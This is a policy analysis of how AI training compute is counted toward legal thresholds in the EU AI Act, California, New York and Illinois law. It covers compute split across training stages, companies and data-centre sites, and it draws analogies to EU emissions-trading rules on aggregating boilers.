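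The researcher would also have to know whether the boilers were connected, since two boilers that never shared a technical process may always have been separate installations. Permit applications and site plans contain that information, but someone would have to collect them from authorities in up to 30 countries and read each one.

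## Training divided into several runs or models

The stages of an AI model's training are harder for an inspector to count than a factory's boilers, because they leave little evidence afterwards except the developer's own records and computing bills.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from a broad range of text. It uses another 3 × 10^24 for further training to improve the model's mathematics and coding, and 2 × 10^24 to run an existing model that writes some of the training data. None of the three stages reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^25. One developer does all the work, so it's clear who would owe the duties, and the only doubt is which stages count toward the total.

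### What "cumulative" compute includes

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies the threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, so a developer can't compare each stage with 10^25 separately. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as activities that count. Synthetic data is AI-generated training material, like the text in the example. All three stages therefore count, and the developer is over the threshold.

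A recital can guide how a law is read but doesn't have the force of an article. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. They don't bind developers, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has changed since the guidelines came out, but the amendments that Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk systems.

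Under the guidelines, developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including any compute that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines set no minimum size for a run, so ten rounds of fine-tuning at 3 × 10^23 FLOP each add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the total. Developers therefore could not lower the total by splitting one large run into several small ones, as operators in the EU ETS can by replacing one large unit with several small ones.

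The European Commission also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and for that threshold it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The developer in the example has about 9 × 10^24 FLOP on this narrower measure and 1.1 × 10^25 on the wider one.

In reinforcement learning, a common form of further training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take more compute than adjusting the parameters. The Commission's lists don't mention these attempts, but the compute used to generate them should count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because the attempts clearly contribute to the model's capabilities and look much like synthetic data.

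### Where one model ends and the next begins

An authority has to define an installation's boundary before it can add up the capacity of its boilers, and it has to define a model's boundary before it can add up the training compute. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include all later development of that model by the same provider, before or after release. A pause, a new version number or a change of training data therefore doesn't reset the count.

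The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, had first proposed in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that a developer's own later training would create a "distinct model" if it used more than a third of the threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The further training in the example uses almost exactly that amount. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, the final version applies the one-third test only to other companies that modify a model.

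This change affects the compute total less than one might expect. Under the draft, a distinct model built from existing parameters would have needed its own documents and risk assessment, but its total would still have included the compute used to produce those parameters.

The European Commission kept that rule for inherited weights, which are most of a model's parameters. If a developer starts a run with an older model's weights, or merges the weights of several models, the earlier compute counts toward the new total. Inherited weights are the closest thing in AI to the pipe between two boilers. Someone with access to the files can check whether a run began with them. A developer who gives them up loses the benefit of all the earlier training, which makes splitting unattractive, as it is for boilers that depend on each other.

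If the developer instead starts a second large pre-training run from random weights, the second model is a new model with a new count. This seems right, because it inherits none of the first model's weights.

Recital 111 leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts, because it describes activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10^24 a year later. A lawyer could argue that the count stopped at release. The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle, so on its reading the model passes the threshold in the second year. That reading is easier to defend if the developer releases an updated version, because the extra training came before that version was deployed.

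The guidelines also require developers to add up their compute earlier than the AI Office had proposed. Under the proposal, providers would have estimated only the pre-training compute before the large run starts, which is 6 × 10^24 in the example and would not yet have required notification. The European Commission now expects them to estimate the cumulative total at that point. A developer that plans all three stages must notify the Commission within two weeks, before most of the training has happened. A developer that plans only the first two, which total 9 × 10^24, must keep tracking its total and notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10^25.

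### How precise the total is

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. The Commission's own figure for an NVIDIA H100 chip is 989 trillion FLOP/s. Ten thousand of them running for 18 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer adds chips halfway through, it calculates each period separately and adds the results.

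The second method uses the model's design. For large language models of the usual type, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the pre-training figure in the example.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token because it runs forwards through the model and then backwards to correct it. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore generate around 10 trillion tokens with the 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example.

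Developers usually discard some of the synthetic text they generate. Suppose this one keeps a tenth. If only the text it kept counted, synthetic data would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded text, which puts this developer over the threshold and triggers the extra duties. It gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and reasons that all 100 were necessary to get those 10.

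The estimate also has a wide margin of error. A provider may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, whereas the total in the example is only 10% above the threshold. A reported estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.1 × 10^25. A provider still can't pick the lowest defensible number, because it must use its best judgement and document its assumptions. But two honest developers that did the same training could report totals on opposite sides of the threshold, which would rarely happen with boilers.

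However, a wrong total is easier to correct under the AI Act than in the EU ETS. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The argument has some chance of succeeding at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the leading models use far more. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In the EU ETS, no authority can include a 19 MW boiler on the grounds that it is unusually polluting.

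### California's count

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that has begun training is covered if it intends to exceed the threshold, so it can't put off complying until it does.

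SB 53 adds the later training to the total. This is simpler than the approach in Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning a model it already covered, of 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million.

SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. If every stage in the example were ten times larger, pre-training and further training would total 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. Including synthetic data would raise the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. The state could argue that the law's list of later training is not exhaustive and that the developer used all this computing power to train the model. The developer could reply that running a finished model to write text is not, in ordinary language, training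 a different one. The AI Act avoids most of this argument by mentioning synthetic data in its preamble.

### What the model could not have been made without

Under the test in EPZ, whether the power station could run without its coal, the further training in the example clearly belongs with the pre-training, since there would have been nothing to train further without the pre-trained model. Tests of a finished model can clearly be left out, as the European Commission does, because the model's parameters would be the same if nobody had tested it.

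Whether most other compute was indispensable depends on how one describes the result. The developer could have made a model without synthetic data, but probably not one as good at mathematics. Nearly all the compute is indispensable if the result must be a model with exactly these abilities, but very little is if any working model will do. The same doubt arose after Granarolo about how well a factory has to run without one of its boilers. The Commission avoids this problem by asking whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, which is an easier test to meet, and then listing exceptions.

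Suppose a developer pre-trains a model twice with slightly different settings, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP each time, then keeps the better version and deletes the other. By the reasoning about the 100 samples, both runs were necessary to find the better one, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But the European Commission also leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". No weights or data from the deleted version survive, so one could say that it contributed only a lesson about settings.

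The second reading probably fits the text better, but it makes an odd distinction, because selecting good samples and selecting good runs are much the same activity on different scales. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count discarded branches of training, because leaving them out could hide a substantial part of a project.

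Before a large training run, developers carry out many small experimental runs to choose its settings. They could hardly choose well without these experiments, so a test based only on whether runs were indispensable would count them as part of the large run. It would also count the experiments behind earlier models, from which the developer learned its methods, and there would be no obvious place to stop.

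The Commission's exception for lessons learnt by humans limits which experiments count, much as the requirement of a technical connection does. An experiment counts only if something more than knowledge, such as weights or data, passes from it to the model. The wording fits less well if software runs the experiments and adjusts the next run by itself, because no human has learnt anything. A better test might be whether any output of the experiment went directly into training.

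**Teacher models.** In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs if they are synthetic data that isn't public, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 2 × 10^24 to generate outputs, and trains a student on them with 3 × 10^24. Without the teacher's training, the student's total is 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the whole project took 5.5 × 10^25. The student depends on the teacher much as the power station depended on the coal yard, and the outputs correspond to the conveyor. EPZ therefore supports including the teacher's training. Granarolo supports excluding it if the teacher is a product in its own right, because the teacher's training then didn't serve the student's. That argument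 fails if the developer built the teacher only to produce students.

One objection to including the teacher model's compute is that it would be counted again in the total of every student. Double counting would be a serious flaw in the EU ETS, where operators would pay twice for the same tonne. It matters less under the AI Act, which doesn't charge for each operation.

A better objection is that a student small enough to run on a phone would exceed the threshold, and so count as a systemic risk, just because its developer had trained it on the outputs of a very large model. Such a rule would be too broad for many students, though not all. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, reusing an existing model can produce one that is as capable as the original, or more so.

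The exclusion also matters less if the law already covers the teacher. A teacher on the EU market with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is itself subject to the extra duties. Coverage is less certain if the developer keeps the teacher in-house, but the European Commission treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Producing the training data for a commercial student could well count as such a process.

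The student may not be a separate model. The European Commission mentions distillation as one reason for reading "model" broadly, and treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. On that reading, a student distilled from the provider's own regulated teacher would be regulated along with it. But the exclusion for the teacher's training applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thinks the two can be separate, though its guidelines don't explain how to tell whether they are.

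### One base model behind several products

Developers often turn one pre-trained model into several products. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes three versions of it, for coding, medicine and customer service, each using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each version's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP including the base model's training, but training the base model and all three versions takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

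The guidelines support either figure. On a literal reading, all three versions are later development of one model by its provider, so their compute is added together and the family is above the threshold. But developers are supposed to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the training on medical texts contributed nothing to the coding version, so on this reading each version is below the threshold. The oil tank shared by the greenhouse and the laundry raised the same difficulty.

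The second reading suits the purpose of the AI threshold better, because someone who uses the coding version gets none of the benefit or danger of the other two versions' extra training. A workable rule would start from the weights the developer releases and trace back everything that went into them, counting each item once. Each version's total would include the base model's training but not the other versions' extra training. If the developer later merged the weights of all three versions into one model, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25, because all three would have contributed to it.

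Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models, since very similar models often behave alike and testing each separately may be redundant. They don't propose a rule for deciding which models belong to a family. Their approach would suit some duties, such as keeping the weights secure, because a developer can use the same safeguards for all of its models. It would suit risk assessment less well, because a small amount of extra training sometimes changes a model's behaviour greatly.

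### Three proposals for the count

Casper and colleagues propose the widest count, in which a developer would include all the compute it uses for anything that contributes to the finished system, including teacher models. It could leave out resources that were already openly available, such as a free dataset or a downloaded model, and work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would explain each estimate and exemption in an itemised report so that regulators could check them.

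The difference from the Commission's approach can be large. Suppose that the developer in the example had also trained its own teacher model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and abandoned a branch of training that took 1 × 10^24 FLOP, and that 5 × 10^23 FLOP of its further training only taught the model to refuse criminal requests.

| Compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Spent | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
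|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Further training for capabilities | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Synthetic data that isn't public | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Abandoned branch | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 11 or 12 | 31.5 |

The wider count can sometimes be smaller. If a developer builds on an open model, the Commission includes the compute used to train that model, while Casper and colleagues would normally leave it out. To stop a developer from publishing its own half-finished model and then excluding it as an open resource, they suggest counting anything the developer released within, say, six months before starting the new model. A base model released seven months earlier would still add nothing to the total. For a developer's own models, the Commission's rule is better because it doesn't depend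 on release dates or on who else can download the weights.

The European Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data when counting a model's training compute, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the internet, but a developer knows which data it generated and published itself. The guidelines don't treat this case separately. An exception like the one Casper and colleagues propose for recent releases would resolve this.

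The proposal is weakest on research. It accepts that a company's experiments are never neatly divided between models and relies on the itemised report to show the company's choices. The report can help a regulator judge a particular case, but the regulator still has to decide whether the experiment counts.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommended a narrower count in 2024. Casper and colleagues, who criticize the recommendation, say it leaves out the training of a teacher model. The Commission's final guidelines also leave this out, but Casper and colleagues read the draft as including it, so on this point the final version is closer to the industry's position. The Forum and Casper and colleagues would both leave out open resources and accept reasonable estimates.

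Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, and partly about Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, around 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the initial compute.

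Under a rule that counts fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of pre-training compute, the further training in the example would count, because it is 50%. But a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1.2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning would count as 9 × 10^24, because the fine-tuning is about 13%. Under the AI Act, its total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A 15% rule also has to apply to all rounds of fine-tuning together, since five rounds of 10% each would otherwise add nothing. The rule seems to save too little paperwork to justify leaving this compute out, since a developer needs records of its fine-tuning anyway to know whether it has passed 15%.

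Pistillo and Villalobos's other recommendations, for both the United States and the EU, would adjust the total for techniques that save compute. For a model trained with the help of an existing one, they suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as anything up to 3 × 10^25. This would cover capable students without adding all of the teacher's training compute to every small one.

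Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute. If s is the share saved, a model that took C operations would otherwise have needed C / (1 − s). For a C of 4 × 10^24, that is 5 × 10^24 with a 20% saving and about 1.7 × 10^25 with a 76% saving, so the choice of s determines whether the model exceeds the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. Better experiments could narrow the range, but the adjusted total would still be an estimate of what the developer would have needed to do. As with the EU's shared-chimney test, the authority would usually know less about the answer than the company it regulates.

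## Training divided among several companies

In the last section one developer did all the training, so it was clear who was responsible for the total. Suppose instead that three companies train a model in sequence, with the second and third each starting from the weights the previous company produced. They use 9 × 10^24, 2.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. The final model has taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, although no single company has used that much.

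In the EU ETS, the authority adds up every boiler in an installation, whoever runs it, and then works out who operates each one. AI laws tend to start from a company and count what that company did or ordered. The total can therefore depend on whether the companies dividing the training are contractors, partners, subsidiaries of one parent, or unrelated companies that downloaded a published model.

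### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act puts its duties on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The duties apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

The easiest case is training done by contractors. If a customer has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the European Commission treats the customer as the provider. Training that others perform on the provider's behalf is also part of the model's lifecycle. A customer that orders the three stages from three contractors therefore has a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify the Commission. It needs each contractor's figures to calculate this total, so it should ask for them in the contract.

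A supplier that develops a model on its own account and then sells it to another company in the EU is itself the provider. Which company is the provider therefore depends on whom the supplier trained the model for, which may be hard to tell if the supplier adapted a model it already had.

According to the European Commission, the provider in a joint venture is usually the coordinator, though it may be the venture itself. Either way, there is one model with one provider, and the partners' compute adds up to 1.4 × 10^25. If each partner sold the model under its own name, each would seem to fit the definition of a provider. They might then duplicate some paperwork, but the total compute would be the same.

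The position of subsidiaries is less certain, because the definition of a provider doesn't mention corporate groups. If a parent plans all three stages and the last subsidiary sells the model, the natural reading is that the other two worked on the seller's behalf. That argument is weaker if each subsidiary has its own budget and publishes its own version. The prohibition of abuse could apply to a sham split, but a group may have ordinary reasons to keep a research company in one country and a product company in another.

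### The one-third rule

An unrelated company that changes somebody else's model is a "downstream modifier". The European Commission considers that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The limit is set as a share of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed limit would apply to small changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications exceeded a third of the original compute, but expected the number to grow.

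Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It already counts as a systemic risk, so a company that modifies it using another 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission, while a company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP has no duties as a provider.

If the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it using more than a third of the original's training compute becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. It must document only its changes and the new training data. The guidelines' passage on modifiers and systemic risk covers only originals already classed as having systemic risk. Under the general rules, however, a provider must count the compute behind any weights it inherits. A company that adds 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 exceeds the one-third threshold and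 brings the total to 1.25 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission.

A company that modifies a model using no more than a third of the original model's training compute is normally not a provider. The guidelines make no exception for a modification that takes the model's total training compute past 10^25 floating-point operations.

### A chain of three companies

Suppose company A publishes its model, B downloads and improves it, and C does the same with B's version. The companies have no agreement, and each places its version on the EU market. For now, assume that everyone knows the compute figures and that all the compute went directly into updating parameters.

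| Company | Compute added (10^24 FLOP) | Total behind the weights (10^24 FLOP) | One-third limit (10^24 FLOP) | Status on the Commission's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | None | Provider with ordinary duties |
| B | 2.5 | 11.5 | 3 | Not a provider |
| C | 2.5 | 14 | 3, or about 3.8 | Not a provider |

C's limit depends on whether the "original model" is A's or B's. The guidelines don't specify which it is in a chain, but C is below the limit either way.

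A has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it released the model under a free and open-source licence, it is exempt from most of the documentation. A doesn't have to count the training done by B and C, because later training counts as part of A's model only if A does it or someone else does it on A's behalf. B and C have no duties as providers. Nobody therefore has to notify the Commission of a model that took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, although A would have had to if it had done all three stages itself.

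The Commission's reasons for the one-third rule don't fit this chain well. The rule imposes duties on those who make large modifications to systemic-risk models, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider's risk assessment can account for smaller changes. But A's model was below 10^25 FLOP, so A never had to assess systemic risk, and B and C have no assessment to rely on.

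The Commission could reach a different result. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could argue that B significantly changed the model's systemic risk by taking its training compute past 10^25 FLOP. It could also designate the model based on its capabilities or impact. In either case, it would first have to find out about the model, which nobody in the chain has to report.

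### What each company would have to know

A can count its training compute from its own records. B needs to know A's training compute to calculate a third of it, and C needs both companies' figures to calculate the total.

The AI Act does little to help B get those figures. The European Commission's questions and answers list computational resources among the information a provider keeps for the authorities. The list for companies building on the model covers its intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not compute. The provider of an open-source model without systemic risk doesn't have to prepare either set of documents. B isn't a provider, so it has no duty to prepare such documents for C.

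B could try to estimate A's compute. If B can download the weights, it can count the parameters, but it also needs to know how much data A used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

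B's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP is 75 times the second limit of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. B would therefore become a provider because A kept its figure secret, whereas B would have no duties for the same modification if A had published the figure. As a provider, B would have to calculate a cumulative total that depends on A's figure, which B doesn't have.

Even a published total may not be enough to work out the limit, because for models without systemic risk the guidelines use the narrower count, which leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data. If A had used 2 × 10^24 of its 9 × 10^24 for that purpose, the limit would be a third of 7 × 10^24, or about 2.3 × 10^24. B would exceed it and become a provider. B's cumulative total, which includes the synthetic data compute, would be 1.15 × 10^25, so it would have to notify the Commission.

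The result can also change if A is outside the EU and has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU. A company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU then counts as the model's provider, even if it did no training. If B did this, its additional training would count as a provider further developing its own model. On that reading, the one-third rule wouldn't apply, and B's total would again be 1.15 × 10^25.

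### Revenue and compute in three American laws

Some American state laws deal expressly with corporate groups, but mainly when they measure revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person, directly or through intermediaries. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

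Frontier developers of any size must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 53*, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

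Suppose a subsidiary with $10 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its parent has revenue of $2 billion. The subsidiary is a large frontier developer, because the law adds the two revenues together. Moving the model into a small subsidiary therefore doesn't avoid the extra duties.

California's compute threshold, unlike its revenue threshold, doesn't mention affiliates. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. If the parent divided the same training equally among three subsidiaries, each would have used 4 × 10^25. Read literally, the definition would cover none of them, so the revenue threshold wouldn't apply. California could argue that the parent trained the model through its subsidiaries, but it would have to do so without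 a statutory definition of "person".

New York uses the same tests for affiliates, revenue and compute, but its amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Three subsidiaries following one plan would very likely count as one person with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

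The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework from 2028, has the same revenue test and almost the same definition of a person. Its compute test is worded a little differently, as it covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and omits the phrase about what that person "has used, or intends to use".

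This difference could matter for unrelated companies. Suppose every stage in the chain of A, B and C were ten times larger. B's model would have 1.15 × 10^26 operations behind it if the count includes A's original run, which seems the better reading. B itself would have used only 2.5 × 10^25, so California and New York would each have a frontier model without a frontier developer. Illinois could more easily argue that all the computing power behind the model counts, although "using" could also refer to B's own chips.

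The treatment of contractors is also less certain under these laws than in the EU. None of the definitions of a frontier developer mentions a person who has a model developed by others. A customer that pays three contractors to do the training may count as the person who trained the model, but that is open to interpretation. New York and Illinois could treat the customer and its contractors as acting in concert.

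None of the three laws defines "control". A young company might train a frontier model while a much richer one owns 40% of its shares and supplies most of its chips. The richer company's revenue would count only if this arrangement amounts to control. Under the test EPA applied to the Pennsylvania landfill, supplying the chips would not amount to control without the power to dictate decisions.

New York will at least collect some information about ownership. Large frontier developers must file a statement every two years, and sooner if a frontier model changes owner. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. The threshold for publicly traded groups is 50%. The New York State Senate text requires these statements only from developers that are already large, so they won't reveal a group whose compute the authority never added together.

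### Formal partners as one developer

Casper and colleagues propose a rule that would cover most planned collaborations. Their definition of a developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, and they count compute that the developer buys or its partners supply. Contractors and joint ventures would therefore have a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Subsidiaries with a formal agreement would have the same total, though the proposal has no separate rule for affiliates.

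The definition also affects their treatment of open models, which a developer may leave out of the total unless it recently released them itself. If A and B had a formal agreement, B would also have to count A's recent release, because "developer" includes partners. The companies therefore could not remove the first 9 × 10^24 from the total just by publishing the weights between stages.

Without an agreement, A's model is a free resource to B, and B's version is a free resource to C. A then counts 9 × 10^24, and each of the others counts 2.5 × 10^24. B leaves out A's compute, which the Commission's rules would require B to include if it were a provider. New York's phrase "acting in concert" may cover more cases, because companies can follow a common plan without signing anything. But it doesn't cover B and C if they simply found a useful model online.

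Casper and colleagues leave out open resources for two reasons. Records of how people made them are often inconsistent, and anyone can already use them without effort, so they set a minimum level of capability for everybody. The second reason is persuasive for A's model but less so for the whole chain. If B also publishes its version, the minimum rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25, and nobody has had to assess the increase.

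### Applying the control test

In Granarolo, the Court asked who controlled how the unit ran and therefore how much it emitted. The nearest equivalent question for AI is who decides what training to do, on what data and for how long, and who decides what happens to the weights. The Commission takes a similar approach in a footnote about customers who fine-tune a model through its provider's online service, where it says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider modified the model.

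A customer that specifies the data, the length of training and the use of the weights controls its contractors' work. It resembles a factory that buys the fuel and sets the boiler's hours while another company supplies the staff. If the contractor instead designs the model as it sees fit and the customer only puts its brand on the result, the contractor meets the control test, but the AI Act still makes the customer the provider. The Act's rule seems better for duties that continue after release, because the public deals with the customer.

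A joint venture with its own managers controls its own training. If the partners can only veto each other's plans, none of them clearly has control, since Granarolo's right to approve works was not enough to give it control. A parent company controls its subsidiaries' training if it plans the stages and decides what happens to the weights. If the subsidiaries really make these decisions themselves, each controls its own stage.

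When unrelated companies A, B and C train a model in turn, none of them controls the whole 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A can't tell B what to train, and neither can tell C. A law that added up only the compute under one company's control would therefore miss this case.

In Granarolo, the Court used control only to identify the operator, not to decide which units' capacity to add together. AI law could likewise first add up all the training that went into a model and then decide who is responsible for the model.

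### Adding up what contributed to one model

A contribution test would count all the compute that went into a model's weights, whoever supplied it. The final model's total is then 1.4 × 10^25 in all four cases. In the chain, B's version totals 1.15 × 10^25, and A's stays at 9 × 10^24 because none of B's or C's work went back into it. Each company would be responsible for the version it places on the market, so the duties would start with B.

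Granarolo only partly supports this test. The Court found two installations because the thermal plant could run without the cogeneration unit, and A's model likewise works without B's training. But B's version could not exist in its present form without A's weights, much as the power station in EPZ could not run without its coal. This one-way dependence is a reason to count A's compute towards B's model, but not B's compute towards A's.

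The main objection is that such a test would burden people who use open models independently. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, adapts it to medical notes with 10^21 FLOP, and offers the result to other hospitals. The adaptation accounts for less than a ten-thousandth of the total compute and takes about 700 hours on a single H100 chip at 40% of peak speed. Under a pure contribution test, the hospital would have to evaluate the model, assess its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, although anyone can already download nearly the same weights. An open-source developer would also lose the exemptions that apply to models without systemic risk.

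Many such users would probably stop publishing their versions or stop using the larger open models. The European Commission defends the one-third rule on these grounds, saying it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

One reply is that a rule could add up the companies' training compute and still limit each company's duties to its own part. The Commission already requires a company that modifies a model to document only what it changed. Lawmakers could take the same approach to systemic risk, so that B would assess what its training added and A would not have to answer for B's work.

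Lawmakers could also keep the one-third limit but apply it to the total added since the last version that a provider was responsible for. B's 2.5 × 10^24 would still be below a third of A's 9 × 10^24. When C added the same amount, the total added would reach 5 × 10^24, exceeding the limit of 3 × 10^24. C would become a provider with a total of 1.4 × 10^25 and would have to notify the Commission.

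The model would still have passed 10^25 at B without a notification. If lawmakers thought that mattered, they could also require a notification from any modifier whose training takes the total over the threshold.

Either rule would need a minimum size. Otherwise, a hospital that used 10^21 FLOP to modify a model could become a provider just because a series of larger modifications came before its own. Ignoring modifications below 10^22 FLOP would prevent this. Small modifications could still add up, as small boilers can under the EU ETS's 3 MW exclusion, but it would take more than 300 in succession to exceed a third of A's compute, while seven boilers just under 3 MW are enough to exceed 20 MW.

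B and C are well above that minimum. At the same speed as before, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.8 million chip-hours, or roughly $3.5 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company spending that much on training can afford to record how much compute it used and send a short notification. A full risk assessment takes more work, and the case for requiring one from B or C depends on how much their training changed what the model can do.

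The harder problem is getting information about earlier training. For the combined limit to work, each published version would need to come with a figure for the total compute used to train it, and modifiers who aren't providers would have to add their own share. C could then add its own compute to B's figure. Without that figure, C might still estimate A's compute from the model's size and a description of its data, but it would have almost no way to tell how long B had trained the model.

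## Training divided among several clusters or sites

A company can split training among several sites without involving another company. Large developers now train some models in two or more data centres at once, mainly because a single site can't get enough electricity. Whether this changes the total counted toward a legal threshold depends on what the threshold measures.

A model threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, wherever they take place. If a developer performs 6 × 10^25 FLOP in Ohio and another 6 × 10^25 in Iowa to train one model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster threshold applies to how fast a group of chips could work, in FLOP/s, so someone has to decide which chips belong to the group before adding up their speeds.

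### The American cluster test

Executive Order 14110 had both types of threshold. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. The order's interim test for a large cluster had three parts:

- The machines were in a single data centre.
- A network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines.
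- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The test lapsed with the order in January 2025, so it is now only a historical example.

Suppose a company had two data centres, each with 60,000 chips that could perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Each had a maximum speed of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, below the limit, but their combined maximum of 1.2 × 10^20 was above it. The order added up only the machines within a single data centre, so the company didn't have to report either one, even if a fast cable joined them. Yet at 40% of its maximum speed, either one alone would perform 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

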